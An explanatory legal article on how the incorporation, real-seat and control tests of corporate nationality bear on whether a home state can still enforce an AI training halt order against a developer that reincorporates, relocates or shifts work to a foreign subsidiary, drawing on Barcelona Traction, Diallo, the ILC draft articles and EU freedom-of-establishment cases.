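# Corporate nationality and AI developers that move abroad to escape a halt order

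## What corporate nationality is and why a halt order depends on it

Corporate nationality is the legal link that lets a state treat a company as its own for a particular purpose. Governments use it to decide which companies they may regulate abroad, tax, defend against other governments or treat as enemies in wartime. Lawyers have three main tests for it. Under the incorporation test, a company has the nationality of the state whose law created it. Under the real-seat test, it has the nationality of the state from which its managers actually run it. Under the control test, it has the nationality of the people who own or control it.

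Corporate nationality matters for artificial intelligence because a government may one day issue a halt order, which is a binding order to stop training, deploying or transferring an AI model, and the developer may respond by moving abroad. The home state is the developer's state of nationality when the government issues the order. The host state is the state to which the developer, or part of it, moves. How much the home state can still demand after the move often depends on whether the developer is still its national.

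### A company as a legal person

A corporation is created when its founders file a founding document with a public registry. The law then recognises it as a person separate from its founders, able to own data centres, hire researchers, borrow money, sue and pay fines. The founders and later investors hold shares, which usually carry votes and a claim on the profits. Shareholders do not own the company's servers or its model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model), and they do not ordinarily owe its debts.

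Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords ruled that he did not have to, because the company was legally a different person from Salomon, however completely he controlled it.

*Fourth report on diplomatic protection* (Dugard, 2003) traces how the International Court of Justice borrowed this separation from national company law in its 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment. A wrong done to a company may cost its shareholders money, but it infringes only the company's rights, so the company has to bring the claim. Shareholders can claim only when the wrong is aimed at their direct rights, such as the right to vote at a meeting.

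A halt order addressed to a developer binds the developer but does not automatically bind its investors, sister companies or subsidiaries, because each is a separate legal person. The investors' nationalities do not determine the developer's unless a legal rule makes them relevant.

A person gets a nationality by birth, descent or naturalisation, usually under a statute that defines who qualifies. A company has no birthplace or parents, and comparing its nationality to a person's can mislead. The United Nations International Law Commission is a body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law. In a 1998 report to the Commission, Václav Mikulka drew on the treatise *Oppenheim's International Law* to list the reasons for caution. People create, run and dissolve companies in ways that have no human parallel. A company owes no allegiance in the personal sense that underlies citizenship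 law. States generally have no nationality statutes for companies, and founders can contrive "an artificial and purely formal relationship" with a state of their choice.

The term "nationality" is still applied to companies because many treaties and statutes refer to a state's "nationals", and officials have to decide whether a given company is one. As a substitute for birth, they may use the place of incorporation, the registered office (the official address in the state of incorporation, which need not be where anyone works), the place of management or the identity of the owners. Mikulka found that incorporation and registered office often create only a presumption of nationality, and that states commonly write their own definition of "national" into a particular treaty or law.

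Corporate nationality causes trouble for halt orders because it is an artificial relationship that can be easy to change. A company may need only a shareholder vote and some filings, whereas a person usually needs years of residence.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish between two powers of a state. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make rules that bind a person or conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance, for example by seizing servers or jailing people for contempt. It normally ends at the state's own border. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

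Territory gives a state both powers over any training run within its borders. If the servers are in Oregon and the researchers in San Francisco, the United States can forbid the run and send officers to stop it. The developer's nationality doesn't affect either power, so a Japanese company training a model in the same building would be in the same position.

If a training run takes place in a data centre in Singapore, American officers cannot walk into the building, and courts in most countries decline to enforce a foreign government's penal or regulatory commands. The United States also needs a justification for applying its rule to conduct in Singapore. Nationality is the least controversial one available, since states broadly accept that each may regulate its own nationals wherever they are.

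The United Nations report gives an example that uses both grounds. When the Security Council imposed an embargo on Serbia and Montenegro in 1992, it required every state to prohibit certain dealings by its nationals or from its territory. The territorial ground covers everyone inside the border, whatever their nationality, and the nationality ground covers the state's own companies outside it, but neither covers a foreign company acting abroad.

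Besides nationality, states claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home, and some American chips and software carry US conditions that still apply overseas. Other governments tend to resist these claims more than they resist a state's authority over its own nationals. So a home state that can no longer rely on nationality may still have other grounds for claiming authority, though usually more disputed ones.

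Even if a developer remains a national of its home state after moving abroad, its nationality makes the state's order valid but gives the state no means of enforcing it. The American oil executive Harry Blackmer moved to France in the 1920s and ignored US subpoenas to testify in trials that grew out of the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. American officials could not bring him back from Paris, but a court fined him $30,000 in each of two cases and ordered the seizure of his property in the United States to pay the fines. The Supreme Court upheld the fines and the seizure in 1932 (*Blackmer v. United States*), reasoning that a citizen living abroad still owed obedience to American law. The property he had left behind gave the United States some means of enforcing its order.

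A developer that moves abroad can end up in Blackmer's position, still bound as a national and still exposed through its bank accounts, customers and staff. If it stays an American national but keeps nothing in the United States, the order still binds it but is hard to enforce. If it becomes foreign but leaves a billion dollars of servers in Oregon, the United States has plenty to seize but needs a ground other than nationality for regulating its work abroad.

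### Why one company can get several answers

The question of which state a company belongs to has no single official answer. Mikulka stressed in the United Nations report that even legal systems that recognise corporate nationality use different tests for different purposes.

Diplomatic protection is when a state takes up its national's claim against another state. Under the traditional rule, a company's nationality for this purpose depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office. This could matter to a departing developer, because while it is solely American, no foreign government can claim it as a national and protest to Washington on its behalf.

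Tax law has its own tests for which country a company belongs to. US federal tax law generally treats a company as domestic if it was formed under American law. British tax law also treats a company formed abroad as resident if its central management and control is in the United Kingdom. Two governments can therefore both correctly tax the same company as their own.

War and sanctions push governments towards judging a company's nationality by who owns it. On 10 April 1940, the day after Germany invaded Norway and Denmark, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8389, which controlled dealings in Norwegian and Danish property. The order counted a company as a "national" of those countries if it was formed under their law, if its principal place of business was there on 8 April, or if Norwegians or Danes controlled it or held a substantial part of its securities. Meeting one condition was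 enough, so a New York corporation controlled by Danes became a Danish national under the order.

It is debatable whether that is really nationality. Mikulka noted that some scholars think wartime rules of this sort identify a company's enemy character rather than its nationality. He made a similar distinction about the Security Council's 1993 freeze on Libyan assets. In his view, the categories of "Libyan entities" under the freeze and companies with Libyan nationality overlapped but were not identical.

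Corporate nationality also determines who can bring claims under investment treaties, which typically let an investor from one state bring arbitration against another state. Many of these treaties define a company's nationality by its place of incorporation. Hansen (2010), in *The Systemic Challenge of Corporate Investor Nationality*, argued that this test alone is outdated for multinational groups because it disregards foreign control and the lack of any economic presence in the state of incorporation.

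GlobalFoundries, a large computer chip manufacturer, has a different nationality under each of the three tests. According to its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the company exists under the law of the Cayman Islands, a British territory with its own company law. Its principal executive offices are in Malta, a town in New York State. Mubadala, the state investment company of Abu Dhabi, held about 80.94% of its ordinary shares on 15 February 2026. The incorporation test points to the Cayman Islands, the real-seat test to the United States (assuming its managers run it from Malta), and the control test to the United Arab Emirates.

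GlobalFoundries expected a share sale in March to reduce Mubadala's stake to roughly 77%. In October, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* that the US government would take an additional 4% stake. Neither change comes close to ending Mubadala's majority, but share sales can change a company's nationality under the control test even when its charter and offices stay where they are.

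A halt order is a form of regulation, and for regulatory purposes a company's nationality depends mostly on the wording of the statute. A legislature can use one test or combine several, as Roosevelt's drafters did. The broader its definition, the more often another state will regard the same company as its own.

### What a halt order could look like

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one of the more specific outlines of a halt order when it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October 2026. Newsom had signed an executive order in September that set up a group to propose stronger AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026) reports the company's central request, which was that officials should be able to seek a court order against a model if a review finds it seriously dangerous. Anthropic had itself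 been under a short-lived federal order in June 2026 that restricted foreign access to two of its models.

*Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic's proposal for court-ordered halts. Independent evaluators would report risks to California's chief legal officer, the attorney general, who could then apply for an order pausing any model that might soon cause a catastrophe. The court's order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Five days later, OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations, which supported shutdown controls but not court orders to block risky models.

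How easily a developer can escape a halt order by moving depends on which of those three targets the order covers. A ban on release in California applies equally to foreign and local sellers, so changing nationality gains the developer very little. Bans on internal use and further work are easier to escape, because a company can do both wherever it has computers and staff. Nationality matters most for an order to stop training.

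California's expert panel went further than Anthropic in its recommendations of November 2026. It recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Khari Johnson, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December.

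Unlike an immediate shutdown order, a court application gives the developer notice, and perhaps time to start moving abroad before any order exists. Anthropic agreed that leading developers should be able to switch their models off quickly but warned, as Rozen reported, that a kill-switch requirement could give officials a "false sense of reassurance".

Federal lawmakers have considered similar powers. House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, and in September a bipartisan group of senators was debating a power to block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge by companies in federal court. Rozen noted that the Senate proposal had not moved forward by late October. On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*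 (2026).

California is not a state in the international sense, so a California company's nationality under international law is American. For simplicity, the example below assumes a federal order.

### The example developer

The example developer is an invented Delaware corporation. Its managers and researchers work in San Francisco, and US persons own 62% of its shares. It wholly owns a London subsidiary, which exists under English law and has its own managers there. On 1 March the US government orders the developer to halt a training run. On that day the developer is American under all three tests, so the United States is its home state.

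After 1 March the developer has three moves open to it, which it could also combine:

- It converts into a Cayman Islands company. The San Francisco office, the staff and the shareholders stay as they were.
- It moves its headquarters to Singapore. The executives go and the board meets there, but the developer is still a Delaware corporation.
- It hands the training project to the London subsidiary. The developer itself does not change at all, and a different legal person now does the work.

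| Company, and what has happened | Incorporation test | Real-seat test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer on 1 March | United States | United States | United States |
| Developer after the Cayman conversion | Cayman Islands | United States | United States |
| Developer after the move to Singapore | United States | Singapore | United States |
| London subsidiary after it takes over the project | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | United States |

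The control column never changes, because none of the moves changes who owns the shares. To become foreign under that test too, the developer would need its American shareholders to sell, and it may be hard to find a buyer for a large stake in a company under a halt order. The London subsidiary was already British under two of the tests before 1 March, so the project could move to a British company without any company changing nationality.

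## The incorporation test and the Barcelona Traction judgment

Under the incorporation test, a company keeps the nationality of the state that created it, wherever it operates and whoever owns its shares. The leading case is Barcelona Traction, a dispute over a Spanish electricity business that the International Court of Justice decided on 5 February 1970. The Court had to decide which government could bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which government could give the company orders, so a home state pursuing an AI developer that has moved abroad needs to know how much of the reasoning applies.

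### The bankruptcy in Catalonia

The Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company was founded in Toronto in 1911 to build a power system in Catalonia. It worked through subsidiaries, three of them Canadian and the rest Spanish. By the time the Spanish Civil War began in 1936, the group supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. Belgium maintained that, from some years after the First World War, Belgians had owned most of the shares, mainly through a holding company called Sidro. Spain disputed this.

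The company had borrowed mostly in sterling. It stopped paying interest in 1936 because of the war, and afterwards the Spanish authorities refused it the foreign currency it needed to resume the sterling payments. On 9 February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of the sterling bonds asked a court in the town of Reus to declare the company bankrupt. The court did so three days later and ordered the company's assets seized. The trustees in bankruptcy then cancelled the subsidiaries' shares, which were outside Spain, and created new ones. They also moved the head offices of two Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona. In January 1952 they sold the new shares at auction to a newly formed Spanish company, which took over the whole business in Spain.

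Spain did all this without ever claiming that Barcelona Traction was Spanish. Spain could act, lawfully or not, because the power stations were on its territory.

Canada protested to Spain from 1948 and proposed arbitration, but by 1955 it had decided that the private groups should settle the matter themselves. Belgium filed a case with the Court in 1958, withdrew it for settlement talks and filed a new one in 1962. Belgium said its nationals held 88% of the shares, so it put their loss at $78 million, which was 88% of its estimate of the company's net value in 1948.

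The Court rejected Belgium's claim by fifteen votes to one, and the only dissenter was the judge Belgium had chosen for the case. It held that the right to claim for the company belonged to Canada. It did not rule on whether Spain had treated the company unlawfully.

### Why the owners' state could not claim

The Court began by distinguishing a company's rights from its shareholders' interests. It compared a shareholder to a creditor, who may lose a lot of money when someone ruins the debtor but has no claim against that person. Belgium had not argued that Spain had infringed the shareholders' direct rights, so it could rely only on their losses.

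Belgium pointed out that no rule of international law forbade the shareholders' state from bringing a claim. The Court answered that Belgium needed a rule giving it the right to claim, which the absence of a prohibition did not provide.

The Court also worried that Belgium's theory would lead to competing claims. If shareholding alone supported a claim, a state could bring one even if only one of its nationals held a single share. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, so several governments might claim over the same events. A state that had paid compensation to the company's government could then face a fresh claim from the shareholders' government, so it would have less reason to settle. The Court saw nothing unfair in founders who incorporate abroad, usually for tax or other advantages, also accepting the risk that the chosen state would decline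 to protect them.

Suppose a Japanese fund holds 10% of the example developer's shares and the halt order makes them almost worthless. Under the rule, Japan cannot claim against the United States on the developer's behalf, because the order was aimed at an American company and the fund has only lost money.

### Lifting the corporate veil

A court "lifts the corporate veil" when it looks through a company to the people behind it. In paragraphs 56 to 58 of the judgment, the Court accepted that national courts do this in cases of fraud, to protect creditors and buyers, and to prevent people from evading legal requirements or obligations. It noted that they usually do it to benefit outsiders who deal with the company, and only exceptionally to benefit shareholders. It then held that international law also allows veil-lifting in special circumstances.

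The Court considered two such circumstances. The first was that the company had ceased to exist, which the Court held meant ceasing to exist in law. Barcelona Traction had lost all its Spanish assets and, according to Belgium, could not pay for its legal defence, but it still existed in law, under a receiver and manager whom a Canadian court had appointed. The second was that the company's own state was unable to act for it, but Canada was able to act and had chosen to stop.

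The Court's discussion of lifting the corporate veil could help a home state more than it helped Belgium. Belgium wanted the veil lifted for shareholders. A government pursuing a developer that had reincorporated abroad to escape a halt order would be an outsider trying to prevent the evasion of an obligation, which is one of the ordinary reasons the Court listed for lifting the veil. However, the list describes what national courts do, and the Court did not say that a state may treat a foreign company as its own national whenever it suspects evasion.

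Wartime laws that classify companies by their owners, such as Roosevelt's 1940 order, did not help Belgium either. The Court regarded enemy-property laws as instruments of economic warfare and refused to draw general conclusions from them.

### The rule, the Canadian links and Nottebohm

In paragraph 70 the Court endorsed the traditional rule, which bases a company's nationality on its place of incorporation and registered office. It acknowledged that some governments require further links, such as local management or substantial local ownership, before they will give a company diplomatic protection. But it found that "no absolute test of the 'genuine connection'" had won general acceptance for companies.

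In paragraph 71, the Court then listed Barcelona Traction's connections with Canada. The company had been under Canadian law for more than 50 years. It kept its registered office, accounts and share registers there, its board had met there for many years, and the Canadian tax authorities had it on their records. The Court called this "a close and permanent connection".

The phrase "genuine connection" recalls the Court's *Nottebohm* judgment of 1955. Friedrich Nottebohm was a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala for decades and became a citizen of Liechtenstein in 1939. Guatemala later treated him as an enemy and took his property, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* (1970) gives the three main grounds on which Liechtenstein lost: Nottebohm had changed nationality to shed his enemy status rather than to join Liechtenstein, his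 real home and business were in Guatemala, and Guatemala was the state Liechtenstein was suing. The Court did not say that Liechtenstein could never protect him against other states.

Paragraph 71 of *Barcelona Traction* can be read in two ways, because the Court said only briefly that there was no analogy with *Nottebohm*. On one reading, incorporation and a registered office are enough, and the company's other links to Canada merely confirmed the result. On the other, those links were part of the reason Canada qualified. Judges Petrén and Onyeama supported neither reading in their declaration, writing that the Court did not need to decide whether companies must have a genuine connection with the state that protects them, because Spain and Belgium both accepted that the company was Canadian.

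The choice between the readings could be decisive for a developer that has just converted into a Cayman company, because it has a charter and registered office there but lacks the 50 years of history that Barcelona Traction had in Canada.

### Jessup, Fitzmaurice and Gros

Three judges who voted against Belgium wrote at length about the facts behind the company's Canadian charter, and they disagreed with each other and with the majority's reasoning.

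In *Separate Opinion of Judge Jessup*, the American judge thought that Canada had no right to claim. He called Barcelona Traction's incorporation a "charter of convenience", comparing it to the flags of convenience that shipowners use to get lighter taxes and labour rules. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas requires a genuine link between a ship and its flag state, and Jessup wanted the same rule for companies. He found that the important decisions had come from Britain, the United States, Belgium and Spain, and rarely if ever from Canada. He also quoted an English judge who had called London the company's financial seat and knew of nothing in Canada except a registered office, some staff and the share registers. He thought a shareholders' state could sometimes claim, but that Belgium had failed to prove that the shareholders were Belgian on the dates that mattered.

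Fitzmaurice accepted the majority's main reason but called the law unsatisfactory. A company's directors must act in its interests, and shareholders can replace them if they don't, but a government has no such duty and may drop a claim for its own reasons while still blocking other states from claiming. He also saw a striking similarity to *Nottebohm*, since Barcelona Traction had incorporated in Canada for tax and other advantages and did all its business in Spain, the state Canada would have been suing. If that disqualified Canada, he reasoned, Belgium should automatically be able to claim. He wanted the Court to hear full argument on the point before deciding. But he acknowledged the case against a genuine-link test, including doubt about whether *Nottebohm* itself was right to replace the certainty of nationality with vaguer criteria.

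In *Separate Opinion of Judge Gros*, the French judge Gros (1970) argued that the right to claim belonged to the state whose economy had suffered the loss, because by the 1940s governments were planning their economies and counting on their nationals' foreign investments. He considered Barcelona Traction Canadian in appearance only. He still rejected the claim because Belgium had not shown that the investment belonged continuously to the Belgian economy.

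All three tests are harder to carry out than a search of the company register. Gros and Jessup had an enormous file, built up over years of litigation, and neither found enough proof in it to connect the company to Belgium. An official who has to decide within days whether a developer is still a national would have much less evidence.

### The International Law Commission's compromise

The International Law Commission took up the question when it codified the rules on diplomatic protection. Its special rapporteur, John Dugard, urged it to adopt the Barcelona Traction rule. Martti Koskenniemi, another member, called this one of two rather contentious issues in Dugard's report. At one stage the members leaned towards requiring a company to have its registered office in the protecting state as well as being incorporated there. A speaker at the Commission pointed out that companies are often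 incorporated in one country and have their registered office in another.

The final version is Article 9 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006). Its general rule mentions only incorporation, so a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it was incorporated. The International Law Commission added an exception that moves the nationality to another state, but only if every one of these conditions holds:

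- Nationals of another state or states control the company.
- The company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation.
- Its seat of management is in another state.
- Its financial control is in that same other state.

In one version of the example, the developer converts into a Cayman company and keeps only a registered office there. Because the islands are British, the United Kingdom could protect the company. In a second version, the developer also opens a data centre with 200 engineers on Grand Cayman. The table applies Article 9 to both versions, and to Barcelona Traction for comparison.

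| Condition | Barcelona Traction in 1948 | Developer as a Cayman shell | Developer with real Cayman business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals control it | Yes, if Belgium was right about the shares | Yes, US persons hold 62% | Yes, US persons hold 62% |
| No substantial business where incorporated | Met | Met | Not met |
| Management in another state | Outside Canada, but spread over several countries | San Francisco | San Francisco |
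| Financial control in that same state | Doubtful | Yes, if San Francisco controls the money | Yes, if San Francisco controls the money |
| State of nationality | Probably Canada | United States | United Kingdom |

The shell company stays American for the purposes of diplomatic protection, so the United Kingdom could not take up its case against the United States. The company with a data centre becomes British, even though the same Americans own and run it.

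Because the conditions are cumulative, a developer needs to avoid only one of them. It could establish substantial operations in the Cayman Islands, and the forbidden training run might itself be enough. It could also keep its executives in San Francisco and move financial control to Singapore, because the exception applies only if both are in the same state. The shell could also cite its London subsidiary, which does plenty of business in the United Kingdom. That argument is weak because the subsidiary is a separate company and London is not in the Cayman Islands, but Article 9 does not address overseas territories.

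British protection would be of limited use to the developer. Under Article 10, a state can claim only for a company that was its national continuously from the injury until the formal claim, so Britain could not claim over the order of 1 March itself. It might be able to claim over a later seizure of the Oregon servers, but it could still decline to act, as Canada eventually did. Governments have also not turned the articles into a treaty, so Article 9 binds states only so far as it reflects customary law, and much less state practice supports its exception than its general rule.

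### Diallo

The Court returned to the subject in a case about Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman who had lived for about three decades in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He ran two companies formed under Zairean law, Africom-Zaire and Africontainers-Zaire, and was trying to collect large debts that the state and oil companies owed them. The government detained him and expelled him in 1996.

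Guinea sought to claim for the companies as well as for Diallo. It argued that a shareholder's state may bring a claim when a company's own government has harmed it, because nobody else can. Jessup had found wide agreement on this exception in 1970, and Fitzmaurice had said he would have allowed Belgium's claim without hesitation if Barcelona Traction had been Spanish.

In its 2007 judgment the Court held that customary law contained no such general exception. It left open a narrower one, for foreigners whom a state forces to incorporate locally before they can do business there. Guinea could go ahead only with claims about Diallo's own rights. In 2010 the Court found that the Congo had violated his personal rights by the way it arrested, detained and expelled him, but had not violated his direct rights as a shareholder. In 2012 it awarded Guinea $95,000.

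*Diallo* makes the incorporation test stricter than it looked in 1970. As long as the example developer is a Delaware corporation, the governments of its foreign shareholders cannot bring a claim against the United States on its behalf. Those investors would need a treaty that gives them a claim of their own. A developer that expects a halt order therefore has a reason to acquire another nationality before the order is issued.

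### From protection to regulation

A halt order raises the question, which none of these judgments settled, of whether the state that is entitled to protect a company also has the sole right, as its national state, to regulate what the company does abroad.

One argument for using the same test is fairness between governments. Jessup observed that states were increasingly piercing the corporate veil to regulate foreign companies, and argued that the rules on who may protect those companies should widen to match. The Court did not widen them. In reverse, Jessup's argument implies that a government that cannot bring a claim for a company on the basis of its nationals' shares should not give the company orders on that basis either. A Dutch court took a similar view in the *Sensor* case of 1982, refusing to treat a Dutch subsidiary as American because its parent was American.

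The Court's concern about competing claims also applies to competing orders, arguably more strongly. A company may get more help than it needs if two states bring claims on its behalf, but a developer that Washington orders to stop training and another government orders to continue has to break one country's law.

The argument for wider links is that regulation has never depended on finding a single state. Diplomatic protection concerns one injury and one claim for compensation, so there is good reason to have one claimant, but several states regularly regulate or tax the same company at once. Jessup noted that at least six other countries accepted the American principle of applying competition law to foreign companies. However, a committee of New York lawyers thought that some American claims over foreign companies under securities law broke international law. Fitzmaurice preferred incorporation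 as the test of nationality in public international law but recognised that states had used different tests for different purposes. On the Spanish court's jurisdiction over the bankruptcy, he wrote that international law leaves states wide discretion but also requires moderation and restraint.

As an early example of the wider approach, Gros cited American rules of the time that barred foreign subsidiaries from trading with certain countries if American shareholders held half or more of the capital. He added that a state asserting jurisdiction over a company is only making a claim until the other states directly concerned, or an international court, accept it.

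American lawyers often turn to the Restatements, summaries of the law by a private body, the American Law Institute. Courts often follow them but are not bound by them. Under section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law (2018), a state may regulate if it has a "genuine connection" with the subject of the regulation. Examples in the section include nationality, territory and effects. Section 410 recognises a state's authority over the conduct of its nationals, including companies, abroad, but the section's main text does not define a corporate national.

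Section 213 of the previous Restatement, the Third (1987), gave a company the nationality of the state under whose law it was organised. The Fourth covered only selected topics and did not replace that section. The Third also advised that, outside exceptional cases, a state may not regulate a foreign-incorporated company merely because the state's nationals own or control it.

On this approach, the example developer stops being a corporate national of the United States when it becomes a Cayman company, and the US government can no longer rely on section 410. It could still argue under section 407 that San Francisco management and 62% American ownership amount to a "genuine connection". The International Court declined to adopt that phrase for companies in 1970, but the phrase has more support in the field that section 407 covers.

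Barcelona Traction is therefore good authority that incorporation is sufficient. Few governments would deny that the United States may regulate a Delaware corporation's conduct abroad. It is much weaker authority that incorporation is necessary, because the Court was not reviewing a regulation. A home state that relies on wider links after a conversion has a respectable argument, but it should expect the host state to object. That objection gets stronger as the developer does more real business in the host state.

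### Certainty and the ease of leaving

The incorporation test is attractive because anyone can apply it. The register shows where a company is incorporated, and that does not change when shareholders sell or executives move abroad. A developer, its investors and every government involved can check the developer's nationality at any time. Tests based on ownership or a genuine link may give no clear answer even after years of evidence, as Belgium found in Barcelona Traction.

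The weakness of the incorporation test is that a company chooses where to incorporate. Jessup warned that states can attract companies with favourable charters and then claim them as nationals, even if the companies have no other connection to the state. Barcelona Traction had kept the same charter for half a century, but an AI developer that converts into a foreign company after receiving a halt order can have a new one within months, or sooner if the law of both places allows it.

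The International Court of Justice could accept this weakness because the founders who took the tax advantages of a foreign charter also ran the risk that the chosen state would not protect them. If the same test decides who may issue a halt order, founders still get the advantages, but the danger from an unsafe training run falls largely on people who had no say in where the company was registered. That is a strong reason not to apply the rule unchanged to halt orders. A legislature can keep incorporation as the starting point, which covers every company formed under its law, and add another link to the state that is harder to move.

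## The real-seat test

The real-seat test links a company to the state from which its managers run it. This creates uncertainty because a court has to find out who really runs the company and where they do it. EU law also limits member states' use of the test against each other's companies.

### Why France and Germany adopted it

The incorporation test is older than the real-seat test. Frada de Sousa (2009), in *Company's Cross-border Transfer of Seat in the EU after Cartesio*, traces it to eighteenth-century England, whose overseas trading companies needed to remain under English law while doing all their business abroad. The real-seat test emerged in Belgium, France and Germany in the nineteenth century. It spread because it stopped local businesses from avoiding local company law by registering in another country.

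The promoters of the Moulin Rouge, the Paris cabaret, set up a company in London but went on doing all their business in Paris. The French authorities saw the London company as an evasion of French law, and in 1912 a Paris court punished the promoters for ignoring the French rules on forming companies.

Article 1837 of the French Civil Code now applies French law to every company whose seat is in France, and French courts take "seat" to mean the real seat. Outsiders may rely on a company's registered seat, but the company can't rely on it against them if its real seat is elsewhere. So someone suing a company registered in London but managed from Paris can treat either city as its seat, while the company can't insist on London.

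German judges built the doctrine without a statute, as *End of the real seat theory* explains. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), defended the doctrine in 2000 when it referred a case to the European Court of Justice. As *Überseering BV v Nordic Construction Company Baumanagement GmbH (NCC)* (2002) records, the BGH argued that founders who can choose where to incorporate will choose the law that suits them best. It reasoned that creditors, employees and minority shareholders in the country where the company really operates then lose the protection of that country's rules.

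Strictly, the doctrine decides which country's company law governs a company. That law determines whether the company exists, who can sign for it and who owes its debts. French courts have also used the real seat to decide nationality since the late nineteenth century. But a halt order is not company law, so a German ruling that German company law governs a business would not by itself make that business a German national under an AI statute.

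### How a court finds the real seat

Under the working definition the BGH adopted in 1986, a company's real seat is the place where its managers turn its fundamental decisions into day-to-day acts of management. Suppose a developer's board meets in a Zurich hotel and votes to spend a billion dollars on a training run. Executives in Munich then sign the chip contracts, assign the engineers and set the start date. The real seat is in Munich, because the executives there carry out the board's decision.

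A judge therefore needs evidence of where the senior managers work and give their instructions. This evidence is easy to find for a very small company. In a German case about a California software company, the appeal court put the seat in a town near Nuremberg because the company's president lived there and did all the management himself.

Überseering, a Dutch company that owned a garage and a motel in Düsseldorf, sued a German builder for about 1.16 million Deutschmarks over defective paintwork. During the dispute, two Germans living in Düsseldorf bought all its shares. The German courts found that the company's centre of administration had moved to Düsseldorf with the sale, although the company had never announced a move and was still validly registered in the Netherlands. In practice, then, the real-seat test can depend partly on who owns the company.

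In 2001, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which supervises European free-trade rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, used the case to criticise the whole test. It told the European Court of Justice that courts in different countries could disagree about where the same company was managed. It also argued, long before executives routinely ran companies by video call, that decision-makers in a computerised economy no longer needed to be in the same place.

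Courts can reduce the uncertainty by deciding who has to prove where the real seat is. In a case about a Florida company, a German appeal court required the company to show that its managers worked in Florida, and ruled against it when it could not. Luxembourg law instead presumes that the real seat is at the registered office until someone proves otherwise. The German appeal court's approach would be far more useful to a government enforcing a halt order, because the developer holds the calendars, messages and approval records that could show where its managers work.

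### What happens to a company registered elsewhere

For a long time, German courts held that a foreign company with its real seat in Germany had no legal capacity there unless its owners formed it again under German law. Überseering therefore could not sue its builder, even though another Düsseldorf court had ordered it to pay its architects' fees.

The BGH softened this in 2002, and its *Urt. vom 27.10.2008* (2008), known as the Trabrennbahn (harness-racing track) judgment, shows how the newer rule works. A Swiss company had ended a lease in Germany and was suing for the land and unpaid rent. The other side replied that the company was managed from Germany and so had no right to sue. The BGH assumed this was true and ruled that in Germany the company existed as a German partnership, which needs no registration, and not as a Swiss corporation. The company could therefore sue, but it lost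 on other grounds.

Owners are much worse off if their firm is a partnership, because partners are personally liable for all its debts. They lose the protection of the *Salomon* principle, under which shareholders do not owe their company's debts. A partnership needs at least two members. In 2021 a Munich appeal court held that an English company managed from Germany would count as a partnership or, if it had only one shareholder, as that shareholder's own business. If the example developer ran its London subsidiary from Munich, a German court could therefore treat the subsidiary's debts as the American parent's own.

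The lower court in Trabrennbahn had wanted to exempt the company from the real-seat test because Swiss law resembles EU law in many respects. The BGH refused because Switzerland had deliberately stayed out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and because an exception for Switzerland would have forced judges to compare every other country's law with EU law. The German justice ministry had drafted a bill to adopt the incorporation test for all companies, but the BGH declined to adopt it before the legislature did.

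### Six EU judgments

The EU treaties give companies freedom of establishment, which lets a company formed in one member state set up and do business in another. The European Court of Justice, now the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), had to decide how far member states could still apply the real-seat test without violating that freedom.

In **Daily Mail (1988)**, the British newspaper group's holding company wanted to move its central management to another member state and remain an English company. British tax law required official consent, which the government refused. The Court held that the treaties gave companies no right to move their management abroad while keeping their original legal status. A company exists only through the national law that created it, so that law can set conditions on leaving.

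In *Centros* (1999), an English company that did no business in England applied to open a branch in Denmark, where it planned to do all its business. Denmark refused because the owners were avoiding its minimum capital rules. The European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the branch.

In *Überseering* (2002), the Court held that Germany had to recognise a Dutch company and let it sue, regardless of where its managers were. It called requiring the company to re-form in Germany an "outright negation of freedom of establishment".

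In *Cartesio* (2008), a Hungarian limited partnership wanted to move its seat to Italy and remain Hungarian, but the Hungarian authorities refused. The Court held that they were entitled to refuse. *The cross-border mobility of companies within the European Community* (Cerioni) notes that this upheld the *Daily Mail* position, against the recommendation of the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges. Corporate Law and Governance's *Europe* (2008) quotes the key reasoning that each member state has the power to define the link a company needs to count as formed under that state's law. The Court added that a state has much less freedom to stop a company from converting into a company of another member state.

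The CJEU's *Polbud* (2017) concerned a Polish company that moved its registered office to Luxembourg and became a Luxembourg company. Polish officials would not remove it from their register until it had gone through liquidation, the process for closing a company down. The Polish court assumed that the managers had stayed in Poland, which the company disputed. The CJEU held that a company may convert into a company of another member state even if it leaves most or all of its business behind, provided that it meets the new state's conditions. Poland could not demand liquidation (CJEU press release, *Member States may not impose mandatory liquidation on companies*, 2017).

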